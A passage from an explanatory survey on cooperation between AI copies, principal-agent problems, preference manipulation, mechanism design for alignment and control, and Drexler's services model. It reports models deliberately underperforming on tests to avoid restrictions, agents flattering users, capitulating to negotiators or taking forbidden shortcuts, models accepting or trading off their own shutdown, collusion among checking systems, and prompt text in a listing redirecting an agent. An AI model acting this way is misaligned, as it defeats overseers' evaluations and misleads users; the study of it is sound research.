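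Those beliefs depend on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring simple universes will always include some similarity, because describing two identical agents takes roughly half as much information as describing two different ones of the same complexity. This seems a good reason to expect some similarity, but it is a less reliable guide to how similar two particular agents with different instructions are.

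### Should an agent cooperate with its copy?

In a standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets the following payoffs:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Let $q$ be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken it:

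$$E(\text{cooperate}) = 3q, \qquad E(\text{defect}) = q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$$

Cooperating is better when $3q > 5 - 4q$, or $q$ is above $5/7$ (about 71 per cent). At 90 per cent, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At 60 per cent, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6. In the earlier bidding game between the assistant and the rival's copy, the threshold is slightly higher, at $3/4$.

Causal decision theory treats the choice as an intervention that has no effect on the other agent. If the other agent cooperates with probability $r$, cooperating is worth $3r$ and defecting is worth $5r + (1-r) = 1 + 4r$, so defecting is better by $1 + r$. The matching probability $q$ doesn't appear in either value, so a causal reasoner defects at every $q$, even against an exact copy.

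The threshold is easy to misapply because the probability of a match has to be high after each choice separately, not just overall. Two unrelated agents that each cooperate nine times in ten will match 82 per cent of the time, which is well above $5/7$. But if one of them defects, the other still cooperates nine times in ten, so an evidential reasoner would expect 4.6 from defecting and 2.7 from cooperating, and would defect. An operator who sees in the logs that two copies nearly always hold has therefore learned little about what one would do if the other raised.

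If the assistant gives probability $\alpha$ to the other agent being its exact copy, and otherwise expects it to choose by tossing a coin, then $q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)/2$. This exceeds $5/7$ when $\alpha$ exceeds $3/7$, so an evidential reasoner may cooperate even if it thinks the other agent probably isn't a copy.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would say that this confuses getting good news with causing a good result. By the time the assistant chooses, it cannot affect the copy's choice, and it earns more by defecting whatever the copy does. Cooperating to get evidence that the copy cooperates would be like a shopkeeper hiding the umbrellas so that low umbrella sales will be evidence of dry weather.

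It can rain whether or not the shopkeeper sells umbrellas, but two exact copies given the same input must make the same choice if neither randomises. They can therefore earn only 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. The argument for defecting relies on comparing these payoffs with 5 and 0, which are impossible here. A causal theorist can answer that anyone facing a cooperative opponent would have earned 5 by defecting, so cooperators have just been lucky in their opponents. That is true of opponents in general, but an exact copy can never earn 5 by defecting, because its opponent would defect too.

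The reply is less convincing when agents are only similar. At $q = 0.8$ all four outcomes can happen, and the correlation may come from something the agent already knows. Suppose both assistants tend to raise when laptops are scarce. If the assistant can already see how many are left, its own decision to raise may give it no further evidence about the copy, and an evidential reasoner should then defect as well. Such a reasoner should count only the correlation that remains after it accounts for everything else it knows. The two theories therefore disagree less often than the raw correlation between copies would suggest.

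Meulemans and colleagues build their agents on evidential reasoning partly because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible. They also point out that evidential reasoning fits current language models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. This is a reason to expect AI systems to behave this way, but it doesn't show that doing so is rational. They don't consider functional decision theory because it is hard to formalise in their setting. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

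### Equilibria among similar agents

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Exact copies can't change their strategies one at a time, so Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar other agents are to it, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. For example, if two agents each believe that the other will cooperate exactly when they do, both cooperate. What they observe agrees with their beliefs, but neither tests what would happen if it defected.

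In an embedded equilibrium, common knowledge replaces these private beliefs. The agents know one another's policies and the environment, and they agree on a probability distribution over how their policies may depend on one another. Each agent uses this distribution to predict what would probably happen if it took an action it never takes. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for agents who agree that their policies are independent. If they agree that they are copies, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is also an embedded equilibrium, though it is never a Nash equilibrium. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria depend on beliefs that no common distribution would support.

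The main convergence theorem applies to an infinitely repeated game in which every agent sees all past actions and knows its own payoffs. Each agent must respond optimally to its beliefs, which must contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself, and give every possible history a non-zero probability. Then for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a time after which, with probability greater than $1 - \epsilon$, the agents play a subjective embedded equilibrium to within $\epsilon$. If all the agents also have the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium.

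Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that are identical but don't know it. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and both agents care only about the current round. Each assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being its copy, and otherwise expects the other's policy to be drawn independently from the same prior. With these payoffs, cooperating is better once an agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be its copy. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10 per cent, and that each further round of defection halves the share of policies that would have defected all along, at least in the first few rounds.

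| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 31% | Defect |
| 3 | 47% | Defect |
| 4 | 64% | Cooperate |

Two agents that have only defected against each other thus become convinced that they are copies, and they cooperate from the fifth round on. Their identical moves are stronger evidence that they share a policy than their defections are that the opponent is hostile. If $\alpha$ is too small compared with the prior probability of a policy that always defects, they defect forever. Permanent defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, so a modeller can't predict whether two copies will cooperate without knowing what they initially believe about each other.

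The theory predicts much less about deployed agents, because the assistant can't see every move its rivals make and doesn't know in advance what each outcome will be worth. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in such settings any set of deterministic policies forms a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, if the assistant is convinced that sellers will ban it for raising an offer, it will never raise one and so never discover that they don't. Equilibrium therefore rules out almost nothing unless the modeller has independent evidence about the agents' beliefs or how much they explore.

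The theorems assume a grain of truth, which is harder to arrange when the agent's hypotheses include the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues provide it in two ways. They extend reflective oracles to universes, and they prove the existence of a reflective universal inductor, a new kind of predictor that the programs it predicts can consult.

### Reading the other agent's code

Agents can also cooperate without any beliefs about how similar they are if they can read each other's source code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

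*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that cooperates if and only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and each player earns 3. If one player substitutes any other program, the remaining copy defects and that player earns at most 1. But this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one of the programs makes both defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

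Programs that look for proofs are more robust. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let $\varphi$ be the statement that both cooperate. If there is a proof of $\varphi$, both programs will find it and cooperate, so $\varphi$ is true. The programs' logical system can prove this conditional statement. Löb's theorem states that a system which proves "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" also proves $\varphi$. So a proof of $\varphi$ exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. They don't need to have the same code, and a program that defects can't exploit them, since there is no proof that it will cooperate. Researchers have since checked arguments of this kind by computer.

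Readable code removes the dispute between evidential and causal reasoning, because a player that submits a different program changes what the other program reads, and so causes it to act differently. A causal reasoner can therefore accept a program equilibrium, but has no reason to cooperate in an embedded one. Readable code still doesn't guarantee cooperation, since *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that mutual defection is also a program equilibrium.

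The requirement is hard for purchasing assistants to meet. Companies rarely publish the weights of their best models, and even with the weights, nobody could prove what a large language model will bid. A short program that limits the model's bids would be easier to inspect, but the other side would still need to know that the published program is the one running.

### Forks, continuations and strangers

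It is not obvious which other instances an AI model should count as itself. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested how three models treat other instances when resources are at stake. Each model played an agent that earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for computing. If the agent's balance falls below zero, it shuts down permanently.

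The model chose between two packages of work that each specified what it and another instance would do and earn. The prompt described the other instance in one of seven ways. Four of these were the model's "own continuation", a "fork", an instance with the same weights and a different history, and a model with different weights. The other three were also models with different weights, but with similar goals, similar capabilities, or a record of spending spare credits on video games. Apart from the labels, the descriptions of the continuation and the fork were identical. Both had the same weights and context as the model, including its present choice.

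Perrault and Wilder measured four things:

- The exchange rate is the number of credits for itself that the model treats as equal to one credit for the other instance. A rate of 1 means that it values both equally.
- In the self-sacrifice test, the model could take 1 credit and survive, or shut down so that the other instance would receive 10,000.
- A reverse test offered the model 100 credits for letting the other instance shut down, when 1 credit would have saved it.
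- In the task test, both instances earned the same, but the model could give up some of the work it preferred so that the other got more of the work that the model itself preferred.

The tests were repeated in three settings. In the baseline, the other instance would not learn of the choice. In the public setting, future partners could see it. In the repeated evaluation, the prompt described a training exercise that would run many times, with each model's reward equal to its average credits.

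| Model | Baseline | Public choices | Repeated evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Exchange rate of 1 for continuations, forks and models with similar goals, lower for others | More generous with credits and tasks, no more willing to shut down | Much less cooperative, with a few exceptions, mainly for its continuation |
| GLM 5.3 | Broadly similar to Sol, with some concern for the survival of every kind of partner | More generous to less similar partners | Less cooperative with everyone |
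| Claude Fable 5.1 | Exchange rate of 1 and willing to shut down for nearly all partners | Little change | Values credits for continuations and forks above credits for others |

In the baseline, Sol often accepted its own shutdown so that a partner called a "continuation" would gain credits, but almost never did so for a "fork", although the prompts gave the same facts about both. Sol was also much more willing to let a continuation shut down in exchange for 100 credits than to let most other partners shut down. Perrault and Wilder conclude that, with a continuation, Sol acts as if it were maximising the two instances' combined credits and didn't mind which of them survived.

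The prompts gave no reason for the payoffs or the probability of matching to differ between a fork and a continuation, so no theory that considers only those two factors can explain the difference in results. Sol may associate "continuation" with being the same individual, in which case shutting down for a continuation is closer to moving money between one's own accounts than to a sacrifice.

The experiment can't show whether any of the models reasons evidentially or causally. In the baseline, the other instance never receives the question, so it makes no choice for the model's decision to be evidence about. Evidential and causal decision theory therefore both recommend whatever suits the model's preferences. Agents in a shared workspace, by contrast, all make choices.

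The repeated evaluation comes closer, because copies of the model may face the same question in other runs. If a model is generous to its copies there, that is evidence that they will be generous to it. Fable's behaviour fits this reasoning, while Sol and GLM showed no sign of it. But the prompt defined the reward for "each model", which could mean all instances with the same weights. A causal reasoner that read it this way would also give credits to copies, because those credits would count towards its own reward.

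Perrault and Wilder found that some shifts in Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning, so reading the models' explanations wouldn't settle the matter. GLM mentioned that the situation might be a test or otherwise artificial in 19 per cent of sampled baseline responses, and Fable did so in 4 per cent. Sol almost never mentioned it in any setting. Perrault and Wilder warn that the results may not carry over to other settings, because current models' attitudes to cooperation change easily with the wording of the task. They present the experiment mainly as a method for studying future models.

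A direct test would have two instances play the prisoner's dilemma at the same time, but cooperation might only mean that the model cares about the other instance. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a causal reasoner whose exchange rate is above $2/3$ cooperates whatever it expects the other to do. Sol and Fable both had a rate of 1 for forks in the baseline, so we would expect either to cooperate with a fork regardless of its decision theory. The test would need a model with a rate below $1/4$, where a causal reasoner always defects. An experimenter could then raise the stated probability of matching from 60 to 90 per cent while keeping everything else fixed. An evidential reasoner would switch from defecting to cooperating, while a causal reasoner would keep defecting.

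A causal reasoner might also switch if it mistakenly believed that its surroundings copy whatever it does. Meulemans and colleagues show that such a reasoner can learn to cooperate under the same conditions as an evidential one. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would also have to find out what the model thinks its choice can affect.

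## Whose goals does an agent pursue when several people direct and shape it?

The credit experiments measured models' preferences for themselves and for other instances, but a purchasing assistant's job is to act on what other people want. Its user and its operator want different things, and the developer's training also affects what it does. Even a single principal can have trouble getting an agent to pursue their goal, and several principals may not agree on one. An assistant that can change its user's mind also has some control over its own goal.

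### One principal

Economists study the single-principal case as the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests differ and who knows things the principal doesn't, such as how hard the agent is working. Suppose a shopper hires a scout to find a deal that would save her £100. A careful search costs the scout £20 in time and has an 80 per cent chance of success, while a careless one costs nothing and has a 30 per cent chance. If the shopper could watch the scout work, she would pay £20 for a careful search and keep £60 on average.

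The shopper can't watch the scout, so she offers a share of the saving. Careful searching costs the scout £20 and raises the expected saving from £30 to £80, so the scout needs a share of at least 40 per cent to make the extra effort worthwhile. The shopper then keeps 60 per cent of the £80, or £48. That is £12 less than she would keep if she could watch the scout and pay only the £20. This loss is an example of agency loss, which *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes as a gap between the outcome a principal intends and what the system does.

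Commissions motivate scouts because scouts want money. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, point out that it is less clear how AI agents respond to incentives, since this depends on their training. But developers can program or train an AI agent's objective, which no employer can do with a worker.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) explains that in an assistance game, the human and the agent share one goal, which only the human knows at first. Their interests therefore don't conflict, but the agent starts with less information and learns about the goal from what the human does.

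The human therefore has a reason to teach. Suppose a manager buys one laptop herself, and the assistant then buys nine more based on her choice. Today she would get £10 more value from a light laptop than from one with a long battery life. But if she buys the light one, the assistant will conclude that she cares only about weight, and its nine purchases will each be worth £5 less to her. She does better to buy the one with the long battery life, giving up £10 now to save £45 later. An assistant that assumes she simply bought the laptop she preferred may misread her, so to interpret her choice correctly, it needs to know whether she was aware that it was learning from her.

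### Two principals and two products

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties that may all have a claim on an agent's behaviour. Two of them are enough to cause trouble. Suppose product A is worth 10 to the user and nothing to the operator, while product B is worth 6 to the user and 3 to the operator, which earns a commission on it. If the assistant gives the user a weight of $w$ and the operator $1-w$, the two products score

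$$V(A) = 10w, \qquad V(B) = 6w + 3(1-w) = 3 + 3w$$

The assistant recommends B when $w$ is below $3/7$, or about 43 per cent. This recommendation leaves the user 4 worse off and the operator 3 better off.

The threshold depends on how the two scales compare. If someone measured the operator's benefit in units half as large, the commission would count as 6 and the threshold would be $3/5$. An operator's claim to give users "half the weight" is therefore meaningless without a common scale. Money provides one, though a pound may matter more to a student than to a shop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that engineers can't settle such conflicts alone, because somebody has to decide whose interests take precedence.

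An auditor could estimate $w$, even if nobody has written it down, by changing the commission on B and finding the value $c$ at which the recommendation switches. Then $w = c/(4+c)$, so a switch at 4 implies equal weights and a switch at 12 implies a weight of $3/4$ on the user. This assumes that the assistant trades one party's benefit against the other's. An assistant with a rule against considering commissions would never switch.

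In 1986 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed common agency, in which several principals separately offer incentives to the same agent. The agent's choice then depends on the offers rather than on a fixed $w$. If the assistant cared only about payments, the user would pay up to 4 to have it recommend A instead of B, and the operator would pay up to 3 for the reverse. The user could win by offering slightly more than 3. This would also select the product with the higher total value, since A is worth 10 to the pair and B is worth 9. But users rarely pay for individual recommendations. If only the operator makes an offer, any positive amount is enough to get B recommended.

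Principals also have to respond to each other. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) discusses a problem that Roger Myerson posed in 1982, in which each of two principals sets a rule for turning agents' reports into decisions. If the second principal ignores the reports, the first does best to act on them, and the second then does best to act on them too. But this removes the agents' reason to report honestly to the first principal, which then ignores the reports, and the second responds by ignoring them as well. The cycle then repeats, so no pair of rules is stable. Myerson proved that a weaker kind of solution, a quasi-equilibrium, exists whenever there are finitely many decisions and types of agent.

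When each principal has their own agent, nobody may have the authority to settle a disagreement between the agents. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for such cases, says the principals must then agree, apply a policy they accepted in advance, or go to an arbiter they all recognise.

### Learning from people who want different things

In a multi-principal assistance game, one agent assists several people and tries to maximise, for example, the sum of their payoffs. Each person cares only about their own payoff, so the game is no longer fully cooperative, and people may gain by misleading the agent about what they want.

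Suppose an assistant orders groceries for two flatmates by matching the average of what each has bought before. One flatmate buys no meat, and the other wants meat to make up 30 per cent of the shared order. If both shop according to their real preferences, the shared order will be 15 per cent meat. The second flatmate can raise that to 30 per cent by filling 60 per cent of their own basket with meat.

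A second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that this kind of misleading demonstration works against a whole family of methods that learn by matching averages. A computer can quickly find the most effective misleading demonstration, so we can't rely on cheating being too difficult. In the earlier paper's simulation, two people gave demonstrations to a robot in a small grid world. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when their preferences overlapped with the first person's, but did better by misleading the robot when the first person cared only about something the second didn't value.

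A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits what a better learning method could achieve. A method is straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that the only straightforward methods are those that restrict the choice to two outcomes, those that let one person decide, and random mixtures of these. With only A and B on sale, an assistant could ask each party which it prefers and apply a fixed rule, and neither would gain by lying. But such a rule can't take into account how much each party gains or loses, such as the user gaining 4 from A while the operator loses 3. If the assistant asks for these amounts, both parties have a reason to exaggerate.

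The remedy Fickinger and colleagues propose is to learn from choices that matter to the people making them. If the second flatmate has to eat everything in the 60 per cent basket, misleading the assistant becomes less attractive. Formally, person $i$ chooses a demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i}))$$

where $R_i$ is the person's reward, $g$ is what the robot does after seeing all the demonstrations, and $\beta$ is how much the demonstration's direct consequences matter. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than $M$, every method becomes straightforward once $\beta$ exceeds $M$. Smaller values help too. In a vote between three options with three voters, a third of possible preferences leave room for manipulation when $\beta = 0$, and only a ninth when $\beta = 1$. Unfortunately, a request typed to a purchasing assistant has almost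 no direct consequences, so exaggeration there is nearly free.

People can also shape an agent without having authority over it. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues point out that its creators wanted it to talk like a normal person, while its users wanted entertainment. The pranksters sent extreme messages, much as the flatmate bought too much meat, and they sent a lot of them.

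### Passing the task on

An assistant that gives part of its task to another agent becomes a principal itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* applies principal-agent analysis from economics to a supervisor agent that gives subtasks to specialist agents and combines their answers. The supervisor doesn't know everything the specialists know, and the specialists may have picked up goals in training that differ from the supervisor's.

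One safeguard is to limit permissions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) states the rule that a sub-agent may not receive more authority than the agent that delegates to it. If the user allows £600, no agent further down the chain can spend more. But the rule doesn't make the sub-agent pursue the user's goal. Suppose the assistant weights the user and the operator equally and would recommend A, but asks another firm's agent for a shortlist. That agent gives the user a weight of 0.4, so A scores 4 and B scores 4.2, and it returns only B. No agent has exceeded its authority, yet the user is 4 worse off. The assistant could avoid this by asking for all the candidates and ranking them itself, but it would then do more of the work it meant to delegate.

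The other side of a negotiation can also affect an agent's behaviour. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) sets out a test of whether language-model agents stay loyal to the person who briefed them. The failures it covers include leaking secrets and capitulation, in which an agent reveals nothing but abandons that person's position after ultimatums, false urgency or repetition. For example, a purchasing assistant could keep every secret and still routinely pay what sellers ask. The test also includes harmless requests that the agent ought to grant, because an agent could otherwise avoid leaks by refusing everything.

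### When the assistant can change what the user wants

Suppose the assistant can persuade the user to raise their value for B from 6 to 11, while A stays at 10. If the developer trains the assistant on how satisfied users say they are a week later, it gets a reward of 10 for recommending A and 11 for persuading the user and then recommending B. Training therefore rewards the persuasion even if the operator's interests have no weight. The user's report is sincere, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal a problem.

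Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by extending the Markov decision process. They add a variable $\theta_t$ for the user's cognitive state at time $t$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action $a_t$ affects both the world's next state and the user's:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

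Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so different versions of the same person can evaluate the same event differently. Someone has to choose which version's reward function to use before they can say which policy is best.

Suppose the user buys the product repeatedly, and persuasion takes effect after the first purchase of B.

| Who evaluates each purchase | Always A | Persuade and sell B | Better policy |
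|---|---|---|---|
| User before any persuasion | 10 each | 6 each | Always A |
| User at the time of purchase | 10 each | 6 once, then 11 each | Persuade, if there are at least six purchases |
| User at the end | 10 each | 11 each | Persuade |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time resemble the second row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, is closer to the third row. People compare answers after reading them, so a model can earn a higher score by flattering them or hiding information from them.

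An assistant that serves only a person's original preferences, as in the first row, may stop them from changing their mind for good reasons or cause changes they come to regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

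Making the agent short-sighted doesn't always work either. In the second row, an assistant that considers only one purchase has no reason to persuade the user. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and reduces trust later, so a short-sighted recommender chooses it when a far-sighted one may not. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be much use. Their most careful proposal permits only policies that every version of the user would consider at least as good as having no AI system. If the user would have bought A without the system, this rules out persuading them to buy B, because the original user loses 4, and in some of their examples it rules out doing anything.

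We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is wrong. If B does last longer and the user didn't know that, the same table describes useful advice.

Evidence from language models in 2025 and 2026 supports the first part of this story better than the second. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving a chatbot already in public use, describes models that predict whether users will continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. These predictions largely agreed with the developers' main measure of quality, but the developers found them unsuitable as direct training targets. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and not to give one when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question. The developers now use the predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

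Training on satisfaction can therefore reward the wrong behaviour in a real product, but that doesn't mean the chatbot changed what its users wanted. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems which learn individual preferences might gradually shift them in commercially valuable directions, but this is an argument about what could happen. A direct test would randomly assign users to assistants trained on either immediate or later satisfaction. It would ask them to value A and B before the experiment, afterwards, and again after some weeks without an assistant.

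### Designing incentives for an agent with unknown goals

All the models of conflicting principals above assume that the agent's goal is known or that designers can set it. Mechanism design does not require this assumption. It is the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to rules under which self-interested people will produce it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents when the designer knows neither their preferences nor their capabilities.

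Incentives can be rewards, as when developers reinforce some kinds of behaviour in training, or permissions. Mathematically, permission is a special case of reward in which forbidden actions have a reward of minus infinity. The designer chooses between reward schedules based on what the agent "reports", which means any behaviour before deployment, including test scores and past conduct. An agent can hide a capability by doing badly in a test, but it can't fake one it lacks.

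The first main result is a revelation principle. If a designer can achieve an outcome with any such mechanism, they can also achieve it with one in which the agent reports honestly and then does as recommended. The rules must deter an agent from combining a false report with disobedience, such as pretending to be weak and then taking a dangerous action.

The example of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests, shows when evaluations are worth having. The right action $\theta$, such as the share of a budget that a purchase needs, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human's loss is the square of the error. An AI agent with bias $b$ aims for $\theta + b$, so it overspends. If the agent can take any action, the best spending limit for the human to set is $1-b$.

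Suppose a weaker model can't spend more than 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1, while a stronger one has no such restriction and a bias of 0.3. The designer would like to limit the stronger model to 0.7 and let the weaker one spend up to 0.8. But the stronger model could then fail a capability test on purpose to get the higher limit. If the biases are swapped, the ideal limits are 0.9 for the stronger model and 0.7 for the weaker one. The stronger model would then gain nothing by failing, and the weaker one can't pass. Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that when bias falls as capability rises, testing works as well as knowing the model's true capability. When bias rises with capability, they show that testing does no better than a single limit for all models.

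They also consider a designer who hands the choice of incentives to a weak monitor, which observes the strong agent's bias but has a bias of its own. The monitor can approve or reject the agent, restrict what the agent may do, or set the agent's rewards. If it sets the rewards, it can make the agent pursue exactly the monitor's goal. The table uses their formulas to give the human's expected loss, multiplied by 1,000, for a monitor with a bias of 0.1 and an agent with a bias of either 0.3 or zero.

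| Chance that the agent is biased | Approve or reject | Restrict actions | Set rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 20% | 18.0 | 14.8 | 10 |

The human should give the monitor more control only when the agent's bias is a bigger threat than the monitor's own. Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of rewards that removes this trade-off if the human knows how large the monitor's bias could be. Whenever the monitor misstates the agent's bias, the menu makes the agent take an extreme action in some situations, which hurts the monitor more than the misstatement could help it.

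When there are several agents, the designer can score each agent's report against the others' reports. If agents of different types have different beliefs about one another, sufficiently large rewards can then bring about any behaviour the agents are capable of. Bergemann and colleagues present this result as a benchmark. It assumes that the designer can give unlimited rewards at no cost, which is more plausible when the rewards are numbers in a training program than when they are money.

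*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the approach to lasting relationships, where future permissions become an incentive. For example, an assistant that stays within £600 this month can spend £1,000 next month.

### Does a language model have preferences to work with?

The mathematics requires an agent that chooses as though it were maximising something. Economists can design an auction without knowing how bidders' brains work, and Bergemann and colleagues propose to treat AI systems the same way, an approach they call functionalist. On this view, saying that a model prefers A to B may be just a short way to describe consistent choices.

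One objection is that a model's choices may not be consistent enough to describe in this way. Bergemann and colleagues cite two studies that suggest otherwise. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT's choices in allocation problems often pass standard tests of economic rationality, and Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models' choices between pairs of options are more transitive and fit a utility function better. But an agent with settled preferences over outcomes shouldn't be very sensitive to labels, and GPT-5.6 Sol's willingness to shut down in Perrault and Wilder's credit experiments depended on whether the prompt called the other instance a "continuation" or a "fork".

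These findings are compatible because a model can choose consistently under each prompt, yet choose differently from one prompt to another. Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and say that their results can be read as conditional on it. That is reasonable when one designer controls the prompt, but in a network, the operator, the user and a seller's product listing may all add text to it, possibly after the evaluation. The agent may then spend money according to different preferences from those it showed in the evaluation. Tian's model allows an agent's type to change over time, but requires the designer to know how likely each change is.

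This objection applies less to some of the incentives than to others. A payment system that rejects anything over £600 works whatever the model prefers, because it blocks the purchase instead of discouraging it. The objection applies more to honest reporting, which depends on the agent's choices responding to what will happen after the test. Models have underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions, which suggests that at least some do respond to such consequences. Bergemann and colleagues add that a model could behave as if it responded to them without understanding the situation, if developers retrain every version they catch misbehaving and keep the versions they don't catch.

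## Can a network of tools and services be capable without a central goal-directed agent?

The mechanisms that Bergemann and colleagues design work only if some part of the system responds to incentives, and such a part may be hard to find. An operator could split the purchasing assistant into separate programs that interpret the user's request, search for laptops, estimate their reliability, negotiate the price and pay. Each program would do its job and stop, and none would have the goal of finding the user a good laptop. If such a system could do everything a single agent can, theories that start from one agent and its goal would describe only one way to build a capable AI system.

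### The case for services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could reach and exceed human ability at practically any task through a network of services, without a central goal-directed agent. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. He calls the full range of these services comprehensive AI services. They include developing new services, so the range can keep growing without any system having to rewrite itself.

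Drexler's argument starts from how organisations work. A chemical company can do things no single employee could, because its chemists and accountants learn different skills in parallel and rarely need each other's knowledge. Machine learning can produce a similar division of labour without anyone planning it. Drexler cites a translation system in which thousands of small "expert" networks came to specialise in different aspects of text during training.

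He then separates learning from performance. People learn by doing their jobs, but a released AI system can stay fixed while its developers pool data from all its copies and build a replacement elsewhere. A translation program therefore does not need to be able to improve itself.

Drexler also argues that even a very intelligent system can have a goal that is limited in scope and time. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis is best known as a warning that a very intelligent system might have a harmful goal, but it equally allows for one whose only goal is to translate the sentence it has been given. Such a system would gain nothing from acquiring resources or ensuring its own survival.

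A task has to limit resources and side effects as well as time. Drexler himself recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that playing the best possible game of chess could require turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The office tasks that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues set were also short, and some models still took forbidden shortcuts.

The last premise is that a system made of rational agents need not maximise any utility function of its own. Drexler points out that there is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one. Suppose three services rank laptops A, B and C, and the scaffold compares them two at a time by majority vote.

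| Service | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Reliability | B | C | A |
| Delivery | C | A | B |

When the three services vote on the laptops in pairs, A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. No utility function can produce this ordering, so the system as a whole lacks consistent preferences even though each service has them. This proves only that a system of agents can lack a utility function. If all three services ranked the laptops the same way, the votes would follow that ranking.

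Drexler concludes that people would have little reason to build a general agent with open-ended goals, because services could already do whatever such an agent could. He offers this both as a description of how AI is developing and as advice on how to develop it safely. The advice could be good even if the description were wrong.

Drexler thinks services could help people build dangerous agents, and he sees no clear line between services and agents. He also expects the collection of services to drift towards the convergent goals that theorists attribute to single agents. Operators keep useful software and pay for services that sell, so the systems that remain will look as if they had been seeking survival and resources. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms and compares them to those of the world economy, where companies pursue the same ends without a central plan.

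### What language models changed

Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He has since accepted that this considerably weakens his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, and he now thinks people will probably build such agents. He still believes the services model fits current AI quite well, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs with further training and prompts, and often combine several models in one product.

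Language models also make it harder to say which components have goals. A model with no stable goal of its own may still act like an agent that has one if its prompt suggests such an agent. In the laptop network, a seller could put such a prompt in a product listing. A program that estimates reliability from a fixed table of repair records can't be redirected in this way.

Drexler proposes having several AI systems suggest answers while others look for flaws. He argues that collusion would be difficult if the systems were numerous and different from one another, had no memory of earlier cases, and could each expose a bad answer. Using one model for every role is cheaper, but the critic may then miss the same flaws as the system it is checking, even if the two never communicate. Different prompts or further training can make copies less alike, but an operator would need to test whether their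 mistakes had become independent.

### Taking an agent apart

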